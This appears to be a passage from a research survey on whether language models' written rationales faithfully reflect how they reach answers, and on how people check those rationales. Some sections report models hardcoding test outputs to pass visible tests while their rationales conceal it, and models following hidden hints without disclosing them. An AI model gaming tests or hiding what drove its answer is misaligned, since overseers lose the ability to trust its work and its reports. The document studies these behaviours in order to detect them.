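Creswell and Shanahan tested the system on ProofWriter, a set of true-or-false logic problems, and on EntailmentBankQA, a set of school science questions that come with supporting facts. One version of the science questions includes only relevant facts, and the other adds distractors. The baselines write a whole proof in one call, with the question available throughout, and either state an answer themselves or pass the proof to a halter. Some systems also use a search, in which another model scores partial traces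 and the program continues the most promising ones. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Method | ProofWriter | Science, relevant facts | Science, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter, a proof-writing model, with an answer | 53.5 | 50.0 | 35.0 |
| Whole proof and answer | 65.4 | 64.6 | 7.8 |
| Whole proof, halter | 79.9 | 78.5 | 60.3 |
| Whole proof, halter, search | 85.4 | 82.9 | 76.2 |
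| Selection-inference, halter | 78.3 | 72.4 | 55.9 |
| Selection-inference, halter, search | 88.1 | 83.2 | 72.9 |

The complete system reached 88.1% on ProofWriter and averaged 78.1% on the two versions of the science questions, far above the models that generate their own answers. Much of that lead comes from the halter and the search. With both, the whole-proof model averaged 79.6% on the science questions, slightly better than selection-inference.

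The restriction made a much larger difference to the traces. With the search, the whole-proof model made up facts on 18% of the science problems that supplied only relevant facts and 40% of those that included distractors. Selection-inference did so on 1% and 0%, and the researchers attribute its few cases to badly formatted selections.

They also tested whether answers depended on the trace by deleting the facts from ProofWriter problems and keeping the rules, so that no valid trace was possible. The model that writes a proof and an answer together still scored 61.2%, about four points less than with the facts. Selection-inference without search fell from 78.3% to 29.5%, because it returned "Unknown" for 69.7% of the problems.

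This is good evidence that its answers normally depend on the facts, though it may have taken some shortcuts. It answered only 30.3% of the problems, and nearly all of those answers were correct, while guessing would have been right about half the time. The rules seem to have revealed some answers. On this dataset, the halter receives the statement to be judged along with the last inference, and it may have matched that statement to the conclusion of a rule.

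For the science questions, the researchers replaced each question's context with the context of another problem. Selection-inference then answered 9.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 30.0% for the whole-proof model that states its own answer and 23.0% for EntailmentWriter. This comparison is less informative, because guessing among four options would be right about 25% of the time and only selection-inference could decline to answer.

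The claim that answers follow logically from the context holds only if the context contains enough information and every inference is correct. Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge that most real questions do not come with a context that complete. If the selection model picks two unrelated statements, the inference model may produce nonsense. The inference model can also use knowledge from its training that is not in the selection. Even a valid trace may be one-sided, since the selection model is given the question and could select only the statements that favor one answer.

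### Answering subquestions separately

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), the model supplies the facts from its own knowledge. In factored decomposition, the model breaks a question into subquestions. It answers each one in a new context that does not contain the original question, and may use those answers to write further subquestions. Finally, it receives the original question with all the subquestions and their answers, and chooses an option.

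For example, a user asks whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The model writes a subquestion about when each band formed, gets 1996 and 2004 from separate calls, and answers yes. If the user had added "I think the answer is no", the remark could have affected either date only if the model had copied it into a subquestion.

The researchers tested an assistant built on the same base model as Claude 1.3, using 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. They also tried an intermediate method, in which the model writes and answers the subquestions in a single context:

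| Measure | Chain-of-thought | Subquestions, one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, in percent | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake, in percent | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer, in points | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The intermediate method helps separate the effect of the format from that of isolation. Writing subquestions accounts for most of the increased sensitivity to mistakes, since the figure is already 28.7% in a single context. But it does not reduce the influence of the user's suggestion, and seems to increase it. Only answering the subquestions separately reduced that influence. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the model also needed more of it with isolation before it consistently gave its final answer.

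Factored decomposition is considerably less accurate than chain-of-thought. The same model scored 79.7% with worked examples but no written reasoning, so factored decomposition kept only about a third of chain-of-thought's gain over that baseline. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense out of context, then repeated them without fixing them. The final call also includes the original question and any suggestion in it, so the model can still disregard its subanswers. These results come from one model, and the researchers expected that training models to decompose questions might reduce the loss.

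### Removing the question before the answer

Separate calls are slow and need a program to coordinate them. More recent projects try to build the restriction into a single model that writes a rationale and then an answer. This is difficult because an ordinary model can still attend to the question as it writes the answer. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) calls this the Attention–Markov incompatibility, because in a Markov chain from question to rationale to answer, the question affects the answer only through the rationale. Basu and Chakraborty found that an average of 71% of the attention at the final answer token went to the question and 29% to the rationale.

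Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, delete the question before the model answers. Their reinforcement learning rewards rationales that make the correct answer probable without the question:

R = ln π(answer | rationale) − ln π′(answer | rationale′)

Here π is the model in training, π′ is the original model, and rationale′ is the original model's rationale for the same question. For Maya's pens, "Three boxes hold 36 pens, and she gives away 8" would earn a high reward because the model can get 28 from it, but "Multiply, then subtract" would not.

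Across five sets of problems, the trained models averaged 66.6% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for versions trained and tested with the question available. Most of the difference came from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, where the scores were 55.5% and 68.7%. Corrupting the rationale lowered accuracy by an average of 8.9 points more when the model answered without the question. Some extra loss is expected, because a model without the question has only the rationale to rely on.

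Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the rationale sufficient for the answer but does not guarantee that it describes how the model found the answer. The model could work out 28 while reading the question and then write "28 pens are left", the same shortcut as entering 28 as a constant in a graph. They argue that this is unlikely, partly because hard problems require written steps and partly because training penalizes text that the original model would be unlikely to write. The first reason does not apply to easy questions.

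### Training information to pass through the rationale

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the question in place and change how the model learns. They list three conditions for a faithful rationale, where P is the prompt, C the rationale and A the answer:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, meaning that little uncertainty about the answer remains once the rationale is known.
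- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero, meaning that the prompt adds almost no further information about the answer.
- Necessity: changing the rationale changes the answer.

A rationale can meet all three conditions and still leave out a hint the model used, as can a trace that passes an audit. For example, if a professor's guess leads the model to write a false calculation that ends in the guessed number, the rationale determines the answer without mentioning the professor.

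Jia and colleagues tried four changes to GRPO. None of them affects how the model writes its training responses or how a program scores them, only how the model learns from those scores:

- The update mask stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt while the training program calculates the update.
- The gradient mask keeps the ordinary calculation but blocks the learning signal along the same links.
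- CoT Gradient lets only the rationale's tokens contribute directly to changes in the model's parameters.
- FACT distorts the model's internal representation of the prompt in the direction that most disrupts the update, which makes relying on the prompt less useful.

In the first experiment, a small Gemma model solved arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess, which was correct 75% of the time. With ordinary GRPO, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. All four changes substantially raised the share of rationales that contained the guessed number. This measures disclosure only loosely, because a correct calculation also contains the number when the guess is right. CoT Gradient also raised accuracy on problems with wrong guesses, so it partly prevented the shortcut in this experiment.

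The second experiment is more convincing. Models were rewarded for repairing faulty programs so that they passed tests shown in the prompt. They learned to hardcode the expected outputs in a lookup table, so they passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, their rationales almost never revealed this. CoT Gradient, FACT and the update mask made the lookup code appear in the rationales much more often, while the gradient mask did not. The models still cheated at similar rates, but someone reading the rationales would have been more likely to notice.

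CoT Gradient also had an effect when training contained no hints. Jia and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary maths problems and added wrong hints only in the test. The model followed the hints about as often as one trained with standard GRPO, but when it did, about 90% of its rationales at least implicitly reflected the hint. Its accuracy without hints was no lower than the GRPO model's. They could not run the update mask or the gradient mask at this scale because the computing requirements grow with the square of the text's length. With all four methods, the finished model can attend to the whole prompt again, so the training encourages it to use the rationale but does not force it to.

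### Hiding the question with an attention mask

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, enforce the restriction when the model is in use. The model writes its rationale normally, but as it writes the answer, a mask sets its attention to the question to zero. Before this, they fine-tune the model to base its answer on the rationale. For Maya's pens, the training examples might be:

| Question | Rationale | Answer to learn |
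|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 − 8 = 28 | 28 |
| Original | A false calculation that ends in 30 | 30 |
| Original, plus a hint that the answer is 30 | 36 − 8 = 28 | 28 |
| Removed | 36 − 8 = 28 | 28 |

The model learns to write the rationale only from the first type of example. It learns only the answer from the others, so the training does not teach it to produce false calculations.

Wang and colleagues combined four tests of faithfulness into one score between 0 and 1. Averaged over 12 combinations of model and dataset, their method scored 37% higher than the best competing method in each case, with about the same accuracy (74.9% and 74.8%). Most of the improvement in faithfulness came from the mask. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of easy science questions, the score was 0.165 for the original model, 0.217 with the training alone, 0.627 with the mask alone and 0.646 with both. On a harder set,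 the mask alone lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 84.4%, but adding the training raised it to 86.8%.

But the mask guarantees part of this improvement. One of the four tests replaces the rationale with dots and measures how often the answer changes. On the easy science questions, this rate rose from 4.2% for the original Llama model to 63.6% with the full method. With the question masked and the rationale gone, however, the model has only the answer options to go on, and random guessing among four options would change the answer 75% of the time. The result therefore confirms that the mask hides the question, but is weaker evidence that the model reasons from the text of its rationale.

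Another test keeps the rationale and replaces the question. For the same model and questions, the share of answers that changed fell from 35.8% originally to 0.2% with CASE. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, two of the three models did worse on this test with CASE than originally, probably because the mask has to leave the proposition visible for the model to judge it.

The mask can also let blocked information through indirectly, as Sarwar and colleagues' deletion of scratch work did. The model keeps its internal representations of the rationale, and these can contain information from the question. Wang and colleagues also tried removing the question and having the model read only the text of the rationale, as Viteri and colleagues do, but accuracy and faithfulness scores were lower than with the mask. Some of the mask's advantage in accuracy may therefore come from information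 that a reader of the rationale cannot see.

### Rationales that encode the right label

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) studies this hidden information directly. Its models read an input, write a rationale, then make a short claim that a program can verify, such as whether the proof checker Lean accepts a proof. During training, a small classifier predicts the correct label from the model's internal representations, averaged over the rationale. A consistency loss adjusts the model until these predictions are correct.

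In an artificial task, this training made the model's claim depend more on its rationale. When the researchers patched the representations from one rationale into a run on another problem, the claim switched to match the patched rationale in 73% to 89% of cases, compared with 31% without the consistency loss. Models trained without this loss could still make correct claims every time, although the classifier could recover the right label from fewer than 9% of their rationales, so they had evidently learned to make the claim without using the rationale.

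In tests on Lean proofs, the model's representation of a rationale could encode the correct verdict even when its written claim was wrong. The proofs it judged included faulty ones, such as a proof of "p and q" that proves only p. After consistency training on the rationale, the classifier identified the correct verdict for all 200 test examples, but the model's written claim was right only 64% of the time. Without consistency training, the claim was right 52.5% of the time, close to chance.

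The written explanation can also be wrong when both the encoded label and the claim are right. In a task on short programs, the classifier recovered properties such as running time with 98.6% accuracy. Given selection sort, which repeatedly moves the smallest remaining item into place, one model correctly claimed that the running time grows with the square of the list's length, but its explanation described a program that adds up a list in a single pass. In a controlled rerun, only about 18% of explanations gave the right running time, partly because the training data deliberately paired programs with mismatched explanations. The experiment therefore shows that the consistency loss does not correct bad explanations, even when its weight is increased 10,000-fold, but it does not show how often they would occur without such data.

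An attention mask could help by making the claim depend on the explanation. Ananthula and Kumarappan describe such a mask for Go, which lets the claim attend only to the explanation, not the board, but they report no comparison with an unmasked version. They tested a similar mask on the programming task. The classifier still recovered every label, and 80% of the written claims were correct, compared with 100% when the mask only stopped claims from attending to one another. None of the 20 explanations they reviewed from the masked model was correct.

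That last result needs to be replicated, because a faulty text decoder garbled the output in those runs and the researchers did not rerun the masked model. When they reran the unmasked model with a standard tokenizer, its explanations were fluent but still described the wrong programs. They propose using reinforcement learning to reward text that a verifier confirms, since the consistency loss acts directly only on the model's internal representations.

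## Scoring the steps of a structured rationale

In Ananthula and Kumarappan's tests, a model could classify a program correctly and still explain it wrongly. Scoring only the final answer misses such mistakes, so researchers also grade the rationale. Early methods compare each step with a human-written proof. More recent methods need no reference proof and rely on a language model to judge or map the steps.

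### Matching a reference proof

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a set of 1,840 proofs for grade-school science questions. Three trained annotators wrote the proofs, spending about 20 minutes on each. Every proof is an entailment tree. The leaves are known facts, the intermediate conclusions are new sentences that follow from the nodes below them, and the root is the hypothesis, a statement that combines the question with its correct answer.

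The model has to build the tree. In Task 1 it receives only the facts it needs, in Task 2 it also receives 15 to 20 distractors, and in Task 3 it has to find the facts in a large collection. Here is an invented example with one distractor, s5:

```
facts       s1  Eruptions put ash in the air.
            s2  Ash in the air blocks sunlight.
            s3  Plants need sunlight to grow.
            s4  Wheat is a plant.
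            s5  A cactus is a plant.
```

reference   s1 & s2  ->  i1: Eruptions block sunlight.
            s3 & s4  ->  i2: Wheat needs sunlight to grow.
            i1 & i2  ->  hypothesis: Eruptions can stop wheat from growing.

prediction  s1 & s2  ->  i1: Eruptions block sunlight.
            s3 & s5  ->  i2: A cactus needs sunlight to grow.
            i1 & i2  ->  hypothesis
```

The prediction has one wrong edge, because its second step uses s5 instead of s4. Before scoring, a program aligns each predicted conclusion with the reference conclusion that is based on the most similar set of facts. It measures similarity by dividing the number of facts the two sets share by the number that appear in either. The cactus conclusion has a similarity of 1/3 with the reference i2, 1/5 with the hypothesis and 0 with i1, so the program aligns it with i2.

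The program then computes three scores of the form

F1 = 2 × matches / (items in the prediction + items in the reference)

For leaves, the items compared are the facts. A step matches only if it has the same inputs as in the reference, as *METGEN* (2022) explains. An intermediate conclusion matches only if it scores above 0.28 on BLEURT, a trained model that rates how close two sentences are in meaning. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (2022) gives the same threshold. Each score also has an all-correct version, which is 1 if F1 is 1 and 0 otherwise. The overall all-correct score is 1 only if all three all-correct scores are 1.

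| Score | Matches | F1 | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Steps | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Intermediate conclusions | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Overall | | | 0 |

The last step counts as a match because its inputs have the right labels after the alignment, even though a sentence about a cactus does not support a conclusion about wheat. The intermediate score is also uncertain, because the cactus and wheat sentences are so alike that BLEURT could well rate them above 0.28. That would raise the intermediate score to 1 but leave the overall score at 0.

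### Training on reference trees

*SEER* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses such trees for training as well as testing. One model chooses the inputs of each step, and a separate model writes the conclusion. During reinforcement learning, a step gets a reward of 1 if its conclusion rests on exactly the same facts as a reference conclusion, −0.5 if the final tree does not use the step, and −1 if the step is wrong. The smaller penalty for unused steps allows the model to explore somewhat.

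The steps of the eruption prediction would score 1, −1 and −1. The last step counts as a match under the EntailmentBank score, but here it scores −1 because the facts below it include the one about the cactus.

The training target for a step also includes an estimate of future reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes this estimate from whichever step the model writes next. SEER takes it from the step that uses the conclusion:

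target = r + γV(parent)

Here r is the step's reward, V(parent) is the estimated value at the step that uses its conclusion, and γ is the discount factor, set to 0.95. In the eruption proof, the model can derive i1 and i2 in either order, and the target is the same either way.

The table gives the percentage of trees that were entirely correct:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
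| EntailmentWriter (2021) | 34.4 | 23.2 | 2.4 |
| Best earlier result | 38.9 | 33.3 | 11.9 |
| SEER | 40.6 | 34.7 | 12.9 |

The gains over the best earlier results are small, though SEER's step F1 rose by almost 10 points on the first two tasks. On Task 3, the score was 9.1% without reinforcement learning and 11.1% with the ordinary training target, so both reinforcement learning and the tree-shaped target seem to help. The low scores on Task 3 are a weaker measure of reasoning, because in 58% of the errors the search failed to retrieve a fact needed for the reference tree.

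### Valid proofs that do not match

There is another way to prove the hypothesis about wheat:

```
s1 & s2  ->  i1: Eruptions block sunlight.
i1 & s3  ->  i2: Eruptions can stop plants from growing.
i2 & s4  ->  hypothesis
```

Every step of the proof is sound, and it uses exactly the right facts. But only its first step has the same inputs as a reference step, so its step F1 is 0.33, half that of the proof with the cactus. SEER's reward would also deduct a point for the middle step.

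Dalvi and colleagues knew about this problem. They count only the reference tree and its valid reorderings as correct so that scoring can be automatic. They argue that other valid trees are unlikely when the model has few facts to choose from. For Task 3, they removed sentences similar to the reference facts from the collection. They acknowledge that these measures are not foolproof.

Chen and colleagues examined 50 of SEER's trees that had been marked wrong on Task 2 and found that five (10%) were valid. In a typical case, the reference combined three facts in one step and the model combined them in two. If the sample is representative, about 41% of SEER's trees were valid, compared with the official 34.7%. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only five trees, and BLEURT's low threshold may let some faulty conclusions pass.

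The mismatch may be much larger for models that did not train on the reference style. Chen and colleagues also used STREET, a benchmark with reference graphs for several kinds of problem. On 50 of its grade-school maths problems, GPT-4 answered 94% correctly, but only 10% of its reasoning graphs matched the reference. SEER answered only 21.4% of the maths problems correctly, yet 13.4% of its graphs matched. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-4's low graph score to hallucination, but many of the mismatches more likely arose because GPT-4 divided the problems differently. A model whose reasoning was usually wrong would be unlikely to answer 94% correctly.

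### Pairing statements with evidence

LLMSR@XLLM25, a competition at a 2025 workshop, tested whether models can analyze an existing rationale (Li, Wan and Sui, 2025). Systems received a logic question and a free-form rationale and had three subtasks: list the conditions in the question, divide the rationale into statements with evidence for each, and judge whether each statement's evidence proves it.

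Suppose a question includes the facts that Anna sits to the left of Ben and that Ben sits to the left of Carl. The rationale is "Ben is left of Carl, so Anna is left of Carl." Here the statement is that Anna sits to the left of Carl, and the evidence is that Ben sits to the left of Carl. The statement is true, but the verdict should be "false" because the evidence doesn't include anything about Anna.

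Competitors had only 24 annotated training examples. The winning team, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025, *LLMSR@XLLM25*), used models to label more data, then used that data to improve their own model over several rounds. They added a module with rules for well-formed output, fine-tuned with GRPO, and trained the model to critique each pair before judging it. They report that their system outperformed models with ten times as many parameters.

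Li and colleagues came fifth using only prompts and an unmodified 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They chose the number of worked examples on the first test set, so the second is the fairer measure. Their F1 scores on it, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

| What the system had to get right | Score |
|---|---|
| Conditions | 75.33 |
| Statements | 47.26 |
| Statements with their evidence | 20.17 |
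| Statements, evidence and verdicts | 11.64 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is logical judgement rather than extraction, but their scores only partly support this. According to the seventh-placed team's paper, also called *LLMSR@XLLM25* (2025), a pair's verdict counts only if the system has extracted the pair correctly, so most of the loss comes from extraction. The verdicts also look weak. Dividing 11.64 by 20.17 suggests that the model gave the right verdict on roughly 58% of the correctly extracted pairs, while guessing between two verdicts could be right about half the time.

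### Model judges and planted errors

A second model can judge whether each step follows, without a reference. For example, *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) flags each passage that sets of earlier passages contradict or fail to support. Such a method could accept both valid proofs about wheat, but only if the judging model is reliable.

*FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes two biases in model judges. A judge tends to approve of text it wrote itself, and it may treat a link between two steps as logical because the words often occur together. In one example, the task is to compute 1 raised to an enormous power. A rationale reaches the right answer but includes the irrelevant fact that any number to the power of 0 is 1. When a model reviewed its own reasoning, it scored this rationale about as highly as one without the irrelevant fact.

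FACT-E is meant to cancel these biases by comparing each rationale with a damaged version. It cuts the rationale after a step, then has the model write a new continuation with a specified error, such as a wrong operation, a swapped concept or a contradiction. For a right triangle with sin D = 0.7 and an opposite side of 7, the original continuation finds a hypotenuse of 10 and a remaining side of √51. The damaged one treats the remaining side as the hypotenuse and gives its length as 10. A judge then chooses the better continuation. Because the same model wrote both from the same opening, a preference for that model's style should affect them equally.

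The final score is

R = F × C

where F is the share of comparisons in which the judge chooses the original. C comes from asking the judge several times whether the rationale leads to the correct answer and averaging its probability of "true", with each "false" counting as 0. If the original wins 12 of 15 comparisons and C is 0.9, R is 0.72. The rationale with the irrelevant fact about powers scored 0.596.

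The comparison measures how much better the original is than a deliberately bad alternative, so an original with a subtle flaw could win every time against continuations with obvious flaws. The judge is also prompted to choose the more "logical, coherent, and fluent" continuation, so the comparison still rewards fluent writing to some extent.

Choosing among GPT-4o-mini's rationales by this score gave 86.6% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 82.8% for a majority vote over three answers. With Qwen3-14B, both methods scored 92.9%. However, the published prompt for C includes the correct answer. If Sun and colleagues used that prompt when selecting rationales, the judge could simply have rejected those with wrong answers, and the accuracy gains would be poor evidence that the method can recognise good reasoning. The comparisons for F do not have this problem.

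Sun and colleagues call F "intra-chain faithfulness", but it measures whether the steps are correct and follow from one another, not whether they produced the answer.

### Correct steps and steps the model used

Whether a step is correct is a separate question from whether the model used it. If a model writes that Maya's three boxes hold 35 pens and answers 27, the step is wrong, but the model apparently used it. If it reaches 28 and then checks that 28 + 8 = 36, the check is correct but may have no effect on the answer. EntailmentBank's scores and FACT-E measure correctness, while the intervention tests on edited structures measure whether the model relied on a step.

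*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measures use without editing the text, by comparing what a step logically depends on with what the model relies on when writing it. First, a language model reads the finished rationale and finds, for each step, a smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to derive it when combined with the question. This set is the step's support. Linking every step to its support produces a semantic reasoning graph.

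They then measure how the probabilities of the step's tokens change when the model loses access to parts of the earlier text:

D₁ = Σ D( p(· | q, all earlier steps) ‖ p(· | q, support) )

D₂ = Σ D( p(· | q, support) ‖ p(· | q) )

Here q is the question, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the sums run over the step's tokens. The model's input always includes the part of the step it has already generated. D₁ is large if the model relies on steps outside the support, and D₂ is large if it relies on the support. Unfaithfulness is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

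For instance, a rationale might say that Maya has 36 pens, remark that 36 is a square number, and answer 28. Only the first statement supports the answer. If D₁ is 0.1 and D₂ is 1.9, unfaithfulness is 5%. If both are 1, it is 50%, because half the measured dependence is on the remark about squares.

Liu and colleagues tested the measure by privately telling Qwen3-30B that an expert agreed with its original answer and instructing it not to mention this. The average unfaithfulness of its answers rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set. As they had expected, the average over the whole rationale did not rise, because the hint concerned only the answer. These are small shifts in averages over many questions, so a high score for one rationale would be weak evidence of a hidden hint.

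The measure can also be misleading when the model can answer directly from the question. The question is present in every comparison, so D₁ and D₂ are then both close to zero, and the ratio describes only how a tiny amount of dependence is divided. It can be low even though the rationale hardly affected the answer.

Neither unfaithfulness nor the share of dependence on steps off the path to the answer was consistently related to correctness. Qwen3-30B's wrong answers tended to be slightly less unfaithful than its right ones on the two maths sets, but were more unfaithful on questions that combine several facts. However, the model was consistently less certain about its unfaithful answers. Checking both whether the reasoning is sound and whether the model used it therefore requires two separate scores.

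Training to improve the measure has had little success so far. For Qwen3-4B on MATH, ordinary fine-tuning on its own correct solutions raised unfaithfulness from 17.3% to 19.8%. Adding a term to encourage faithfulness gave 19.7%. Also removing off-path steps from the training data lowered it to 18.3%, still slightly above the rate before fine-tuning.

### Adding the structure afterwards

In the main experiments, Qwen3-30B had to write numbered steps, each with a subgoal, reasoning and a result. Liu and colleagues then let the model write freely on MATH, had DeepSeek V4 Pro divide the text into steps without changing a word, and extracted the graph as before. The private hint still raised the unfaithfulness of answers, from 9.2% to 18.5%.

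Other projects also extract graphs from finished text. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) checks whether each extracted claim is true by testing it against an executable puzzle. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tries to predict the quality of reasoning from the shape of the graph alone. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to record which findings a model cited for or against each diagnosis.

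These results weaken the argument that a model has to write in a prescribed form for its steps to be graded. However, the grade then depends on how another model interprets the text. Liu and colleagues compared three extracting models on the same formatted rationales and found that their graphs agreed closely, with F1 scores for the links between 0.92 and 0.95. But all three could make the same mistake, and the comparison did not cover free-form text. In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, the extraction prompt includes the correct diagnosis, which could influence the links GPT-5.4 finds, although the model is instructed to record only relationships that the text states.

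The prescribed format may still have an advantage. On MATH without the private hint, unfaithfulness was 3.1% with the format and 9.2% without it for answers, and 17.7% and 27.8% for whole rationales. Writing out a result for each step may make the model rely more on the steps that logically support its answer. But the comparison covers one model and slightly different sets of questions, and dividing free text into steps may itself have raised the unfaithfulness scores.

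The case for imposing structure in advance is stronger when people want to control the answer, because correcting an executable graph can change the answer. If another model extracts the graph afterwards, corrections to it change only the description of the reasoning.

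## Whether structure helps people check and correct rationales

Calling a format interpretable is partly a claim about readers, so testing that claim requires human participants. Step scores come from programs and other models, and they do not measure whether a person would notice a mistake in a rationale. Some experiments with people measure whether they find errors, while others measure how much they trust the answer or how much control they feel they have. A format can do well on one measure and badly on another.

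### The same solution as text, code or a graph

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 125 undergraduates each checked ten solutions to grade-school maths problems. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error. Each student saw all ten in a single format, either ordinary text, interactive text, interactive pseudo-code or an interactive graph. The researchers produced all four formats from the same tagged content, so the reasoning did not vary between them. Students judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, identified the faulty step.

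| Format | Correct judgements, in percent | Faulty step identified, in percent | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5 | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6 | 79.3 | 59.5 |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5 | 80.1 | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6 | 85.2 | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats beat ordinary text on both accuracy measures by statistically significant margins, but no pair of formats differed significantly in time. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for all three measures, which is almost certainly a mistake, so the pairwise tests are more reliable.

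Besides structure, the interactive formats added a summary of the problem, a consistent colour for each variable and buttons for moving through the solution. Interactive text, which also had these aids, accounts for 7.1 points of the graph's 12.1-point lead in correct judgements and 13.2 points of its 19.1-point lead in finding the faulty step. The three interactive formats did not differ significantly in correct judgements. The aids may therefore have helped more than the change from prose to code or a graph.

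Another problem is that nine of the ten solutions each student checked were wrong. A student who marked all ten as wrong would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format, so a format could raise the first score just by making students more suspicious. The second score is more convincing because suspicion alone helps less in finding the faulty step. Zhou and colleagues chose this mix to cover nine types of error without tiring the students, but with only one correct solution per student, there is little evidence about how often students mark correct solutions as wrong.

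### Static formats and false alarms

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, removed the interactive features. They had GPT-5 solve maths, logic and factual problems using six prompting methods, and showed the results to 50 participants as static steps. For the error-detection task, each participant judged six solutions to one problem, some with a planted error. The table also includes participants' overall preferences and how far they would rely on the reasoning, from 1 to 5:

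| Format | False alarms, in percent | Error located, in percent | Preferred by, in percent | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5 | 60.0 | 6 | 3.32 |
| Ordinary chain-of-thought | 7.7 | 95.5 | 22 | 4.04 |
| Chain-of-thought chosen by majority vote | 12.5 | 73.2 | 0 | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 19.2 | 57.1 | 26 | 3.88 |
| Ordered subquestions | 20.8 | 90.5 | 22 | 3.52 |
| Reusable template | 17.4 | 52.2 | 14 | 3.54 |

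Ordinary chain-of-thought did best on both error measures, although slightly more participants preferred a plan followed by a solution. Explicit plans did not make the organisation much clearer, since participants noticed a shift in the reasoning in 60% of the planned solutions and 58% of the ordinary ones.

Lim and colleagues emphasise that participants considered subquestions best for locating errors, even though this format most often led them to see errors in correct solutions. This emphasis is a little unfair to the participants, because subquestions did help them locate errors, at a rate of 90.5%.

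These differences rest on few judgements. Each participant judged each format once, giving at most 50 judgements per format, split between correct and faulty solutions. A false-alarm rate of 7.7% would be 2 out of 26, and 19.2% would be 5 out of 26. Each format also came from a different prompt, so the formats differed in wording, length and detail as well as structure. For the factual problems, the researchers planted errors in only two of the six formats, so the location rates do not all cover the same problems. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that more structure always helps, but only weak evidence that plain text is best.

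In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment comparing formats with more similar content. They had a model write an argument map, which links a conclusion to the reasons for and against it, and produced a text and a graph from the map. They tested the text and the graph with 204 participants on verbal and visual reasoning problems. Their main measure was trust calibration, or how well people's trust in an answer matches whether it is right.

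On verbal problems, the graph improved calibration, especially on hard questions, but participants found it more demanding and less satisfying than text. On visual problems, it made calibration worse, yet participants found it more engaging and helpful. In both cases, participants preferred the format that led to worse calibration. The graph also shortened each statement to a few words and let participants expand branches, so these results don't separate the effect of structure from the effects of shorter text and interactivity.

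### When a clear format makes wrong answers convincing

The most direct evidence that a helpful-looking format can raise trust in wrong answers comes from *HoT* (2025), which tests rationales that highlight facts from the question where the reasoning uses them. People took about 47 seconds to judge each answer, nearly 25% less time than without highlights. But the highlights also tended to make them believe the answer was accurate, even when it was wrong, so much of the practical benefit depends on how often the model is right.

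Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, looked for the same effect with science and maths problems too hard for most of their participants to check. They assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. Everyone saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The table gives the percentage of answers that participants accepted:

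| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Full rationale from DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Summary of the rationale | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |

The figures reported by Palod and colleagues do not support their conclusions that rationales persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only the two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The full rationale raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. It also tied with the two-sided arguments for the highest overall accuracy, 60.4%. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, an increase of about four judgements out of 100. The two-sided arguments do look promising for someone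 who mainly wants to avoid accepting wrong answers.

Their results on perceived helpfulness are more worrying, because participants' feeling of understanding was a poor sign that they had judged the answer well. When participants said a full rationale had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they said the rationale had not helped, they accepted 35.6% of answers, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct.

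Some errors are also much harder to notice than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants one moral judgement with a free-form rationale about a picture and a short scenario. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of rationales with a planted contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in 39.4% of those that left out an important step. They reported errors in 15.5% of the sound rationales.

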